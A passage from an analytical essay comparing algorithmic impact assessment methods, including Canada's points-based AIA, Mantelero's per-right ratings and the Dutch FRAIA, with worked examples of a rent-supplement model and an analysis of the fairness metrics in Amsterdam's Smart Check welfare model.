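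Gerards and colleagues give the example of software that uses data about people's sexual behaviour to predict whether their blood is safe to donate. This is a serious intrusion on privacy, so the assessment team has to look hard for alternatives. A questionnaire would be about as intrusive, so it would do little more to protect people's rights. A laboratory test would be much less intrusive, and if it is reliable enough, the blood bank should use it even if it costs somewhat more. If the test misses some infections, the software may be the only way to protect patients, and the team then has to decide whether that protection justifies the intrusion. For a minor intrusion, such as an app that recommends a quieter cycle route, the team can accept weaker evidence about the alternatives and about whether the benefit justifies the intrusion.

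A system can be useful and necessary and still fail the last step of an assessment. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), the English edition of the first FRAIA, includes a fictitious assessment of software that predicts social security fraud. The team finds the software suitable and, with some mitigations, necessary, but rejects it because people of a particular national origin would face more checks and more stigma, and the benefits don't outweigh those harms.

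Instruments differ in when this question comes up, and some leave it out:

| Instrument | Where the assessor considers not automating |
|---|---|
| FRAIA, first version | In the opening question |
| FRAIA, 2026 version | Late in the rights part, and only if existing law doesn't settle the matter |
| HUDERIA | In the early screening |
| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment | In the opening part |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Among the reasons for automating |
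| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | Only as far as the use of personal data is concerned |
| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Nowhere |

The change in the Dutch instrument looks like a step backwards. The first version's opening question included "Why does it require an algorithm?" In the 2026 version, the team goes through the data, the model and the office's procedures before it considers whether it could reach its goals without an algorithm. If the lawyer is satisfied that existing law justifies the interference, the team can go straight to the closing part and may never discuss whether a reminder letter would have worked as well.

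HUDERIA includes "zero questions" in its screening stage, when the answers can still make a difference. They cover whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks and whether existing technology or procedures would solve the problem better. The team also considers what people would lose if the project did not go ahead, which is fair because the old procedure may also be harming people.

For comparing options in HUDERIA, the Council of Europe suggests focusing, where appropriate, on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to the current situation. Gerards and colleagues instead recommend that the team include every problem in the process, even those that existed before the software. The childcare benefits scandal is a good reason to prefer this Dutch approach. A team that counted only marginal risk could have left out the full-repayment rule because it did not come from the model, even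 though the model determined which families the rule would ruin.

### Testing for ethnic discrimination

Equality and privacy come into conflict when an organisation wants to know whether its system discriminates. Suppose 10,000 people submit error-free applications for a benefit, and the model wrongly flags 400 of them, or 4%. If 8,000 applicants belong to the ethnic majority and 2,000 to a minority, the 400 might consist of 240 majority applicants (3%) and 160 minority applicants (8%). The organisation can't detect this difference unless it knows each applicant's ethnicity.

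Removing ethnicity from the model doesn't solve this, because other features such as language or neighbourhood can stand in for it. But a government file of people's ethnicity is dangerous because someone could steal it or use it for another purpose. The GDPR also prohibits processing such data unless a specific exception applies.

A team using the FRAIA would list both equal treatment and data protection and look up the law on each. If the law left a choice, the necessity test would lead the team to look for a less intrusive way to get the same answer, which would make the conflict much smaller but not remove it. The office could test a sample of files instead of all of them. A statistics agency could match the files to ethnicity data and return only the totals for each group, so that no official saw an individual's ethnicity.

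HUDERIA's questions include whether the sector has a history of discrimination that the system might repeat, and whether features of the model act as proxies for protected characteristics. A thorough answer to either may require ethnicity data. Another question covers the risks of processing sensitive data, so a team that uses ethnicity data to test for discrimination has to record that test as a risk. The Council of Europe leaves it to the team and national law to decide whether testing for discrimination or avoiding the use of sensitive data takes priority.

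In UNESCO's questionnaire, fairness and privacy are separate topics, and a team could fill in both without noticing that the answers conflict. For cases where principles conflict, the underlying Recommendation says that organisations should assess the context, apply proportionality and comply with human rights, which means using the legal method again.

A team using value sensitive design would ask minority applicants whether they want the test. Some might want it because they suspect discrimination and can't prove it. Others might refuse to have their ethnicity stored on a government computer under any conditions. The team could make registration voluntary, but the people with the most reason to distrust the office would be the least likely to sign up, which would distort the result. The applicants' answers would still be useful in the legal test, because they show which safeguards people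 would trust.

EU law has moved towards allowing the test. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access, keep the data from third parties and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, extended this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, and kept the safeguards.

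The extension to deployers matters because discrimination may appear only when an office applies a model to its own population, since the provider might have tested it on applicants in another country. But the amendment only gives permission. It doesn't supply the ethnicity data, and an office that doesn't want to know the result can still decide not to test.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

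Like Watkins and colleagues, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) treat impacts as constructed stand-ins for harms. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, they argue that the people doing the assessment, their methods and the body they answer to all shape the result. All three approaches can obscure this by giving the impression that the assessor only has to find impacts that already exist. Engineers will tend to define impacts as things they can measure, such as error rates. Parents who wrote to the Dutch tax authority and got no reply might appear in such an assessment as a low score for explainability, or not at all. Metcalf and colleagues want affected communities to help define the impacts, so that these stay close to the harms people experience.

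One reply is that a stand-in can be constructed without being arbitrary. An eviction leaves a court record no matter who carries out the assessment, so an outsider can compare the form with what happened later. Metcalf and colleagues object to who gets to construct stand-ins, not to stand-ins as such.

The designers of the rights-based instruments have partly accepted the point. Gerards and colleagues say that people will disagree about how important a right is, and ask the team to reach a shared judgment through discussion. HUDERIA includes a "positionality reflection", in which team members consider how their own education, status and workplace affect what they can notice. The exercise is sensible but a weak remedy, since people are bad at listing what they have overlooked. In the FRAIA, only the project leader, the data scientist and the lawyer must always take part, and those three could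 agree quickly for the wrong reasons. Involving affected people is the stronger remedy, if the team does it early enough for them to change the list.

### What a data protection form can hide

Mantelero argues in *AI & Big Data* (2018) that assessments built around data protection concentrate on the quality and security of data and neglect the wider social and ethical consequences. Many organisations already have a procedure for DPIAs, and the same objection applies if they only add a few questions about other rights to the existing form. An office that has a legal basis, collects little data and encrypts it would still have good answers to almost all the questions.

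One of Mantelero's more recent examples is a companion robot for schoolchildren, which could collect hardly any personal data and still influence what children believe. That influence concerns freedom of thought, religion and education. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations likewise concluded that a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is too narrow to replace the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA).

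In *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment* (2021), Mantelero and Esposito analysed more than 700 decisions and documents from data protection authorities in six countries. They found that human rights already underpinned the authorities' decisions about the use of data. Article 35 is broad enough to allow this, but a regulator with specialist lawyers is likely to read it more broadly than a project manager completing a form shortly before launch.

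The ministry's fictitious fraud assessment has a separate row for each right. In the data protection row, nearly every box refers to the DPIA. The row for the right to an effective remedy ends in approval, but the row for discrimination ends in rejection. If the imaginary team had done only a DPIA, it might have had nowhere to record its reason for rejecting the software. Gerards and colleagues deal with this by having assessors pause the FRAIA, complete the DPIA and bring its main findings back, so that data protection remains one right among several.

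## How the severity of an impact is rated

Once a team has listed a system's possible impacts, it has to judge how bad each one is. The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that neither the Act nor the European Commission's guidance gives a method for calculating it. Canada's government adds up points for the whole system to get a single level. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero rates the impact on each right separately and never adds the ratings together.

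The two methods can rate the same system very differently, as an invented example shows. A Canadian federal department pays a monthly rent supplement to 20,000 low-income tenants, who renew their applications once a year. A model scores each renewal for signs of error. The department stops paying the 400 tenants with the highest scores until an official has checked their files, which takes about six weeks. Half of the 400 made no error, but these 200 people miss at least one payment they should have received, and ten of them lose their homes.

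### Canada's points

The scoring rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026. The department answers 65 questions about risk, and each answer adds points to a total of at most 169. The last column of this table gives plausible scores for the rent model.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Rent model |
|---|---|---|---|
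| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 35 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 23 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The impact questions cover effects on rights, dignity, health and economic interests, and how long those effects last. The data questions include whether the system uses personal information and how highly the government classifies it.

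The department then divides its total by the maximum. A result of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and anything above 75% is Level IV (very high). The rent model's 90 points are 53% of 169, which puts it in Level III.

Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover mitigation. Ten of those points are for consultation and 67 are for data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points, which means 62 or more, can take 15% off its risk score.

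With 62 mitigation points, the rent model's score falls from 90 to 76.5, which is 45% of the maximum, and the model moves from Level III to Level II. With 61 points, neither the score nor the level changes.

That one point changes what is required under the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. At Level III, a human must make the final decision. A Level II system can decide without direct human involvement, so it could stop a tenant's payment before anyone had opened the file. Level III also requires training courses for staff and approval from the head of the department, while Level II requires only documentation for staff and no special approval.

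The deduction changes a system's level only if its raw score is not far above a boundary. It moves raw scores of 86 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and scores of 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. A system with all 169 points would still be at 85% after the deduction, so good paperwork can't move the highest-scoring systems out of Level IV.

### What the points reward

The arithmetic looks neutral, but somebody had to choose the weights and thresholds, and several of those choices are debatable.

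The deduction is all or nothing. With 61 mitigation points, the department gets no deduction, and with 62 the rent model's score falls by 13.5 points. A team with 61 points therefore has a strong incentive to interpret one of its answers more generously. The missing point can also come from any safeguard. The department might earn it by removing names from the files it uses for testing. That does nothing for a tenant who can't pay the rent, but the lower score would remove the tenant's guarantee of a human decision.

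The department could instead keep paying tenants while it checks their files. If that cut the impact score from 35 to 21, the raw score would fall to 76, or 45%, and the model would again be in Level II, this time because the department had removed most of the harm. The questionnaire rewards this better solution, but no more than it rewards a well-documented process that leaves the payment rule unchanged.

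A team that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is strict for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but lenient for risk questions. If nobody knows how long it takes a tenant to recover from a missed payment, the team selects the mildest answer, so finding out can only raise the score. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they can't know everything, and again before launch. Giving unknown risks the lowest score is defensible the first time, because a higher score would overrate almost every new project, but it is hard to defend the second time, when the department is about to use the system on people.

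The weights are also odd for an impact level, because the data questions are worth slightly more than the impact questions, at 55 points against 52. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points (36%) and be rated moderate-impact. A system with the opposite scores would have 109 points (64%) and be rated high-impact. No real system would score like this, but the examples show that the level partly measures how complicated a project is and how sensitive its data are. This makes some sense, because a team's answers about impact are partly guesses, and an opaque model running on sensitive data is a warning sign. But a warning sign is only evidence that harm may occur, and the questionnaire adds points for it to points for the harm itself, as if both measured the same thing.

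Consultation makes up only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consults nobody can still earn 67, five more than it needs for the deduction. Without consultation, it might never learn from a tenant that one missed payment can be enough for a landlord to start an eviction, and its impact score would then probably be too low as well.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has recognised that the scoring may need work. Its consultation report for the *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the scoring among the issues to consider in future reviews.

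### Rating each right separately

In May 2026, Mantelero wrote a method for the European Commission's research ethics team. It is non-binding guidance for researchers applying for EU funding for projects that use AI. According to Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026), the assessor rates each right as low, medium, high or very high, without converting the ratings to numbers or averaging them across rights.

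Each rating depends on four things: how probable the harm is, how many people it could reach, how grave it would be and how hard it would be to put right. In the template from DPD en xarxa, the Catalan community whose working group on these assessments Mantelero led, the assessor combines probability and reach into a rating for likelihood, and gravity and difficulty of reversal into a rating for severity. The assessor then combines likelihood and severity to rate the overall impact on the right being assessed. Each time, the assessor looks up the pair of ratings in a table to find the combined rating.

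For the rent model, suppose that the lookup tables place a mixed pair in the middle, so that high and low make medium. A team might then produce these ratings:

| | Social assistance and housing | Equal treatment | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | High | Medium | Low |
| Reach | Low | Medium | Low |
| **Likelihood** | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Gravity | Very high | Medium | Low |
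| Effort to reverse | Very high | Medium | Low |
| **Severity** | Very high | Medium | Low |
| **Overall impact** | High | Medium | Low |

The team bases the housing column on evictions, which will almost certainly happen but affect few of the 20,000 tenants. It rates the impact on equal treatment as medium because the model flags people with irregular earnings more often than people with a steady wage. It rates the impact on data protection as low because the department only uses records it already holds and limits who can see them.

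The low rating for data protection does not lower the high rating for housing. To lower the housing rating, the team has to reduce the risk to housing, for example by continuing payments during the check. It then rates the right to housing again to see how much risk remains. Better encryption would not change the housing rating, but under Canada's method it could help the department reach 62 points. In this example, a team using Mantelero's method would focus on the right problem, while one using Canada's might not.

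Canada's method has the advantage once the rating is finished, because a Level III result obliges the department to have a human make the decision. A rating of "high" for housing creates no specific duty, since the research ethics note is only advice and Article 27 of the AI Act doesn't attach duties to levels of severity.

The scale deliberately has an even number of levels. In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, Mantelero explained that people given three or five levels tend to use the middle one as a catch-all. An even number leaves no middle level, but it doesn't make it any easier to choose between medium and high.

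Methods also differ on where they count the number of people affected. The Catalan template includes it in likelihood. In *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), an early proposal for the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, the assessor calculates severity by adding a number for the people affected to a number for gravity, then gives severity more weight than likelihood. The Catalan approach leads to some strange wording, since the team has to give almost certain evictions a "medium" likelihood. But it benefits small groups, because losing a home remains a harm of very high severity even if it happens to only ten people.

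APDCAT has turned the Catalan method into free software. Rijo's *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026) describes version 1.0.0, published in October for Windows, macOS and Linux. The user describes the system, selects the rights it could affect, enters the four ratings for each right and adds mitigation measures. The program then recalculates the remaining risk and exports a report. It runs on the user's computer without connecting to a server, so an organisation can use it without sharing details of its system.

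The software gives a small town with no specialists a way to start, and should prevent mistakes in combining the ratings. The user still chooses the ratings, and APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. The method had users abroad before the software existed. APDCAT reported in 2025 that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using it as a reference.

### How probable is an eviction?

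Even a simple rating such as probability depends on what the team chooses to count. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it is likely to rain for 40% of the day, in which case you will almost certainly get wet.

Each tenant in the rent scheme has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing their home in a given year because a payment was wrongly stopped. If the cases are independent, the chance that this happens to at least one of the 20,000 tenants is above 99.99%. A team could therefore accurately describe the probability as low for each tenant or very high for the scheme as a whole. In the Catalan method, "very high" is the better rating because the team rates reach separately. If the team also rated probability as "low" because few tenants are affected, it would count the small number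 of victims twice.

A new system has no record of harm, so an assessor who relies only on observed frequencies will estimate the probability of eviction as zero. The estimate can stay at zero for years if the department never follows up on the tenants whose payments it stopped. Gasiola and colleagues warn that when providers and deployers can choose the method, they may pick whichever interpretation makes their system look safest, a practice they call "risk hacking". They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. The rating would take longer to produce, but a reader who saw "1 in 2,000" next to "about ten families a year" would be much harder to mislead.

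### The argument against adding harms together

The main objection to a total such as Canada's has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harms in an assessment concern different rights, and often different people.
2. When an assessor adds up scores, a low score in one place makes up for a high score in another.
3. Protecting one right well doesn't make up for violating a different one, least of all when it belongs to someone else.
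4. A total can therefore fall while somebody is no better protected than before, so an organisation shouldn't use it to decide what protection that person gets.

Almost all the disagreement is about the third premise. The first is true of the rent model and of most systems that make decisions about people, and the second follows from how addition works.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that protecting rights is compatible with quantifying risk, because courts already weigh rights against each other and against public interests. When a court rules that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business, it ranks one above the other. To decide whether an interference with a right is proportionate, it must first judge how serious the interference is. Gasiola and colleagues also argue that the AI Act couldn't work otherwise, because unless regulators treat every system alike, someone has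 to sort systems by how much risk they pose.

I think that this reply succeeds against the claim that nobody can ever compare rights, but the argument above doesn't need that claim.

A court asks whether a particular goal justifies the interference. The department could argue in court that catching errors justifies stopping payments, but not that its excellent encryption does, because encryption has nothing to do with why the tenant lost the money. In a points total, however, good encryption can offset the harm of stopping the payments.

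A separate objection concerns the scale. Ratings from low to very high put harms in order without fixing the distance between them, so "very high" might be twice as bad as "medium" or a thousand times as bad. Adding requires those distances. The usual formula is expected risk, in which the assessor multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = (probability of harm A × severity of A) + (probability of harm B × severity of B) + ...

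Suppose every tenant has to fill in one extra form, and the team gives this a severity of 1 and losing a home a severity of 1,000. The form contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to each tenant's expected risk, and eviction, with a probability of 0.0005, contributes 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5. By this calculation, the extra form is twice as big a problem as the evictions. But the team made up these severities, and if it had chosen 3,000 for eviction, the order would reverse.

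Money could in principle supply a common unit, and courts already put a price on some violations. In one case cited by Gasiola and colleagues, an EU court awarded a person €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully transferred their data to a third country. But the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest working out relative weights from a long series of court decisions instead. That might produce a reliable ranking, but an assessor who knew that courts treat an eviction as worse than a data leak still wouldn't know how many leaks are as bad as one eviction.

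Mantelero's method doesn't add ratings across rights, but it still combines the harms within each right. The housing column covers 190 tenants who fell behind on their rent and ten who lost their homes. The team rated the column's gravity by the worst cases, but another team might have rated the typical case and written "medium". The method would be more informative if assessors rated such different outcomes separately, though each extra rating would make the form longer.

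### What is harder without a total

A regulator that receives forty assessments has to decide which to examine first. If the ratings in each assessment are added into a total, the regulator can start with the highest. Without totals, it may have no rule for choosing between a system rated high for housing and low for privacy and another rated the reverse. It could instead rank systems by their worst rating, but then a system that does medium damage to six rights would rank no higher than one that does medium damage to a single right.

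Separate ratings are also hard to check. In *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, Malgieri and Santos (2025) argue that existing methods rely on vague or circular terms such as "gravity" and "intensity", and that even legal experts lack detailed guidance on how to rate an impact. If the department rates a missed payment "medium" and a tenants' group rates it "high", they have no agreed standard for deciding which rating is right. Malgieri and Santos want assessors to keep measuring severity, but with more specific parameters that cover how an interference appears to an outside observer, how the people affected perceive it, and what it does to groups and society.

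Canada's score is easier to check in one respect, because anyone with the answers can recalculate it. But rating the impact of a missed payment as "moderate" or "high" takes as much judgment on the Canadian form as on the Catalan one, and adding up the answers makes that judgment harder to see without making it more reliable.

A total score helps most with enforcement. Officials can't easily ignore a rule that everything above 50% needs a human decision, but a page of separate ratings leaves them free to decide that a high rating is acceptable. Some researchers have tried to get the benefits of a structured score while still basing the assessment on rights. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, combine a questionnaire with a matrix and apply the result to a lending system called LoanLens.

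A government can impose firm duties without adding the ratings into a total. Gasiola and colleagues describe a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor considers how probable a harm is only after finding it severe enough to matter. They argue that the AI Act already works roughly like this, since it lists uses with severe effects and then exempts some of them if the risk is found to be small. A government could rate each right this way and attach Canada's duties to the result. If the severity rating for any right was high or above, a human would have to make the final decision, whatever the ratings for the other rights. The rent model would trigger this rule because of the evictions, however many points it earned for data quality.

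Such a rule would require human decisions for more systems, including some that don't need them. The government would also need a second rule for systems that do moderate damage to many rights at once. Teams would have a reason to rate impacts "medium" wherever they could, but the government could make that harder by naming outcomes that always count as high, such as losing a home, a job or the right to stay in the country.

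## What counts as fair treatment: the Amsterdam welfare check

A team that rates a system's impact on equal treatment first has to decide what counts as equal treatment in its results. Several definitions are reasonable, and a model can be biased against one group under one definition and against a different group under another. Amsterdam's city government ran into this problem with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city assessed Smart Check at length, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it.

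Outsiders rarely learn much about how such systems perform. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence on how public-sector AI behaves inside the organisations that use it. Amsterdam, however, gave its code, its documents and several versions of the model to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. The reporters therefore had to trust the city's figures. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city could not fully reproduce some of its results, but the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

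### What Smart Check was meant to do

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation may delay the first payment. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to figures a city policy adviser gave the reporters.

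The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted fewer and more accurate referrals to investigators, without bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible, because people must repay any excess benefits. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city expected to spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million annually.

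The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They used an explainable boosting machine, which learns how much each value of a feature should raise or lower the score and adds up these contributions. Staff could therefore see which facts had produced a high score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

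The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. The labels recorded what city staff had thought worth investigating, a judgment the city admitted was open to interpretation, so the model could inherit their biases. The investigated cases were also unlike ordinary applications. More than half of the training data was labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

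Flagged applications went to staff for review and were not automatically rejected. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer checked whether the application really needed investigating, a colleague carried out the investigation, and an employee of a different department made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model.

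### Who approved it and who objected

Amsterdam used more of the available instruments than most organisations would. The register lists a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a separate AI impact assessment and an information security check. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

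The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes welfare recipients and people who represent them, opposed the experiment. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and returned for two more meetings. In response to members' comments, the developers reduced the number of features and stopped using age, but the council still objected. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued", and it took no further part. It also called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

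The 3% figure is a weaker argument than it looks, because caseworkers already screened every application to find those few cases. If the low fraud rate makes screening disproportionate, it counts against the existing process too. The city was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, which are more common than fraud. But the council's broader objection, which no bias test could answer, was that the city should not experiment with profiling on people who depend on the city for their income.

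Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea, and said there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. The city went ahead, and its *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* later used Smart Check as an example of citizens giving "valuable input", without mentioning that they had advised the city to stop.

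### Four ways to measure fairness

The city tested its first model in May 2022. Lighthouse Reports published the results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality as percentages, which are easier to follow as counts. This table applies them to 1,000 applicants from each group, rounded to whole people:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, and flagged | 353 | 209 |
| Not worth investigating, but flagged | 177 | 137 |
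| Worth investigating, but missed | 244 | 261 |
| Not worth investigating, and left alone | 226 | 393 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

Adding up the rows gives 597 non-Dutch and 470 Dutch applications that were worth investigating. These are about 60% and 47% of each group's applications, a share statisticians call the base rate. Both rates are far higher than the city would see in ordinary applications, probably because the data came from past investigations. The difference between them may also be partly due to how closely officials used to look at each group.

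The same eight numbers give four measures of fairness:

| Measure | What it tells you | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | How many people in the group the model flags | 530 of 1,000 (53.04%) | 346 of 1,000 (34.58%) |
| False discovery rate | How many of the flags are wrong | 177 of 530 (33.33%) | 137 of 346 (39.60%) |
| False positive share | How many people in the whole group the model wrongly flags | 177 of 1,000 (17.68%) | 137 of 1,000 (13.70%) |
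| False positive rate | How many of those who should be left alone the model flags | 177 of 403 (43.88%) | 137 of 530 (25.86%) |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures. A non-Dutch applicant who had done everything right had a 44% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position. The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so both groups had grounds to complain.

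### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided that its model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of every group. Officials considered how an unjustified investigation affects people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it reflected how efficient the predictions were, not the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

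City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for the city's developers published in the same month as the first test, shows how a team might arrive at this choice. It contains a decision tree developed at the University of Chicago. The team first decides whether it cares more about who gets selected or about who suffers from errors. If it chooses errors, it then considers whether the system's interventions help or punish people. For a punitive system, wrong flags matter most, and the choice of metric depends on whom the team is most concerned about. The tree leads to the false discovery rate for people the system flags, the false positive rate for people who deserve no intervention, and the false positive share for everyone in the group.

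The false positive share is also more practical, because the city needs only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group to calculate it. For the false positive rate, the city has to know how many of the people it did not flag had made no errors, and it does not normally investigate those people.

None of this makes the false positive share the correct measure. Suppose the city had achieved its goal, and the model wrongly flagged 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each group. With the base rates above, 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants should be left alone, so the model would wrongly flag 37% of those non-Dutch applicants and 28% of those Dutch applicants. The two groups would carry an equal burden, but a non-Dutch person who had filled in the form correctly would still be more likely to be flagged than a Dutch person who had done the same.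 People who think fairness is owed to individuals will find this hard to accept, but it may be acceptable to those who worry about what mass investigations do to a community.

The two measures conflict much less when few applications contain errors. If 7% of applications in one group and 5% in the other had errors, wrongly flagging 100 people per 1,000 in each group would give false positive rates of 10.8% and 10.5%. The choice between the measures therefore mattered more in the city's test data than it probably would have in daily use.

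Two other branches of the tree would have led the team to different methods. The handbook treats the false positive measures as suitable for punitive systems, but the city presented Smart Check as a way to protect people from debt. If that is what it does, a missed error also harms the applicant, and the team should compare how often the model misses errors in each group. The first model missed 41% of them among non-Dutch applicants and 56% among Dutch applicants, so by this standard it served Dutch applicants worse. At the other branch, the team decides whether it trusts its labels. If it doesn't, the tree leads to a method that tests whether the decision would change if only the person's group changed. Amsterdam had admitted that its labels were partly subjective, and every error-based measure depends on the labels being correct.

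Statistics can't settle these choices. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, concluded that they can measure the size of a difference but can't determine whether there is a good reason for it, or who should be compared with whom (Cursor, *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*). Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, made a similar complaint about Smart Check, saying that questions such as "What is bias?" were political. Yet the council learned of the project only in the month when officials planned to start the pilot, after they had worked on it for years.

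The city later accepted part of this criticism. The regional court of audit had reviewed how Amsterdam managed its algorithms in general. It recommended that the city's executive decide for itself whether an algorithm is fair, and discuss with the council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias. Smart Check had already scored real applicants when the executive agreed to both recommendations in its formal reply of October 2023, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

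### Why some measures can't all be equal

It would be convenient if the city could satisfy every definition at once. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, and separately the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this is usually impossible. Chouldechova's version follows from a formula that holds for any group:

False positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)] × share of errors caught

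For the non-Dutch applicants, this is (597 ÷ 403) × (177 ÷ 353) × (353 ÷ 597). The 597s and 353s cancel, leaving 177 ÷ 403, or 44%, as in the table.

If a model has the same false discovery rate in two groups and catches the same share of errors in both, the last two parts of the formula are equal across the groups. The first part still differs if the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ too, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores. A given score can't correspond to the same probability in both groups while average scores are also equal for people with the same actual outcome in each group, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

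Chouldechova and Kleinberg's group showed that certain combinations of measures can't all be exactly equal, but not that every improvement on one measure makes another worse. Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed and compares the work to whack-a-mole.

A counterexample needs only the numbers above. Suppose the city replaced its first model with one that, in each group of 1,000, flagged 250 applications rightly and 150 wrongly:

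| Measure | Gap between the groups, first model | Gap, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 points | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 8.9 points |

The gap has closed on three measures and halved on the fourth. This is consistent with Chouldechova's theorem, because the false positive rates remain unequal, as do the shares of errors caught (42% and 53%). The replacement involves a different trade-off from the one in the whack-a-mole story. It catches 103 fewer errors among non-Dutch applicants and 41 more among Dutch ones, and it wrongly flags 13 more Dutch applicants. These figures don't show whether anyone could build it from Amsterdam's data.

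A gain in fairness doesn't have to cause an equal loss elsewhere, so a team that has picked a measure should still look for models that narrow several gaps. An assessor should accept a trade-off as an excuse only if the team has demonstrated it on its own data.

### Reweighting the training data

The first model failed the city's own test. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they could correct the bias.

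They did so by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. They did the opposite for applications not worth investigating. In effect, the training data then contained fewer non-Western applications that were worth investigating and more that were not, so the model learned a weaker connection between errors and the features that non-Western applicants tended to share. The developers needed nationality data to do this, even though nationality was not one of the 15 features.

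The reweighting worked on the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications worth a closer look. De Koning, who joined after the reweighting, took these results as permission to continue.

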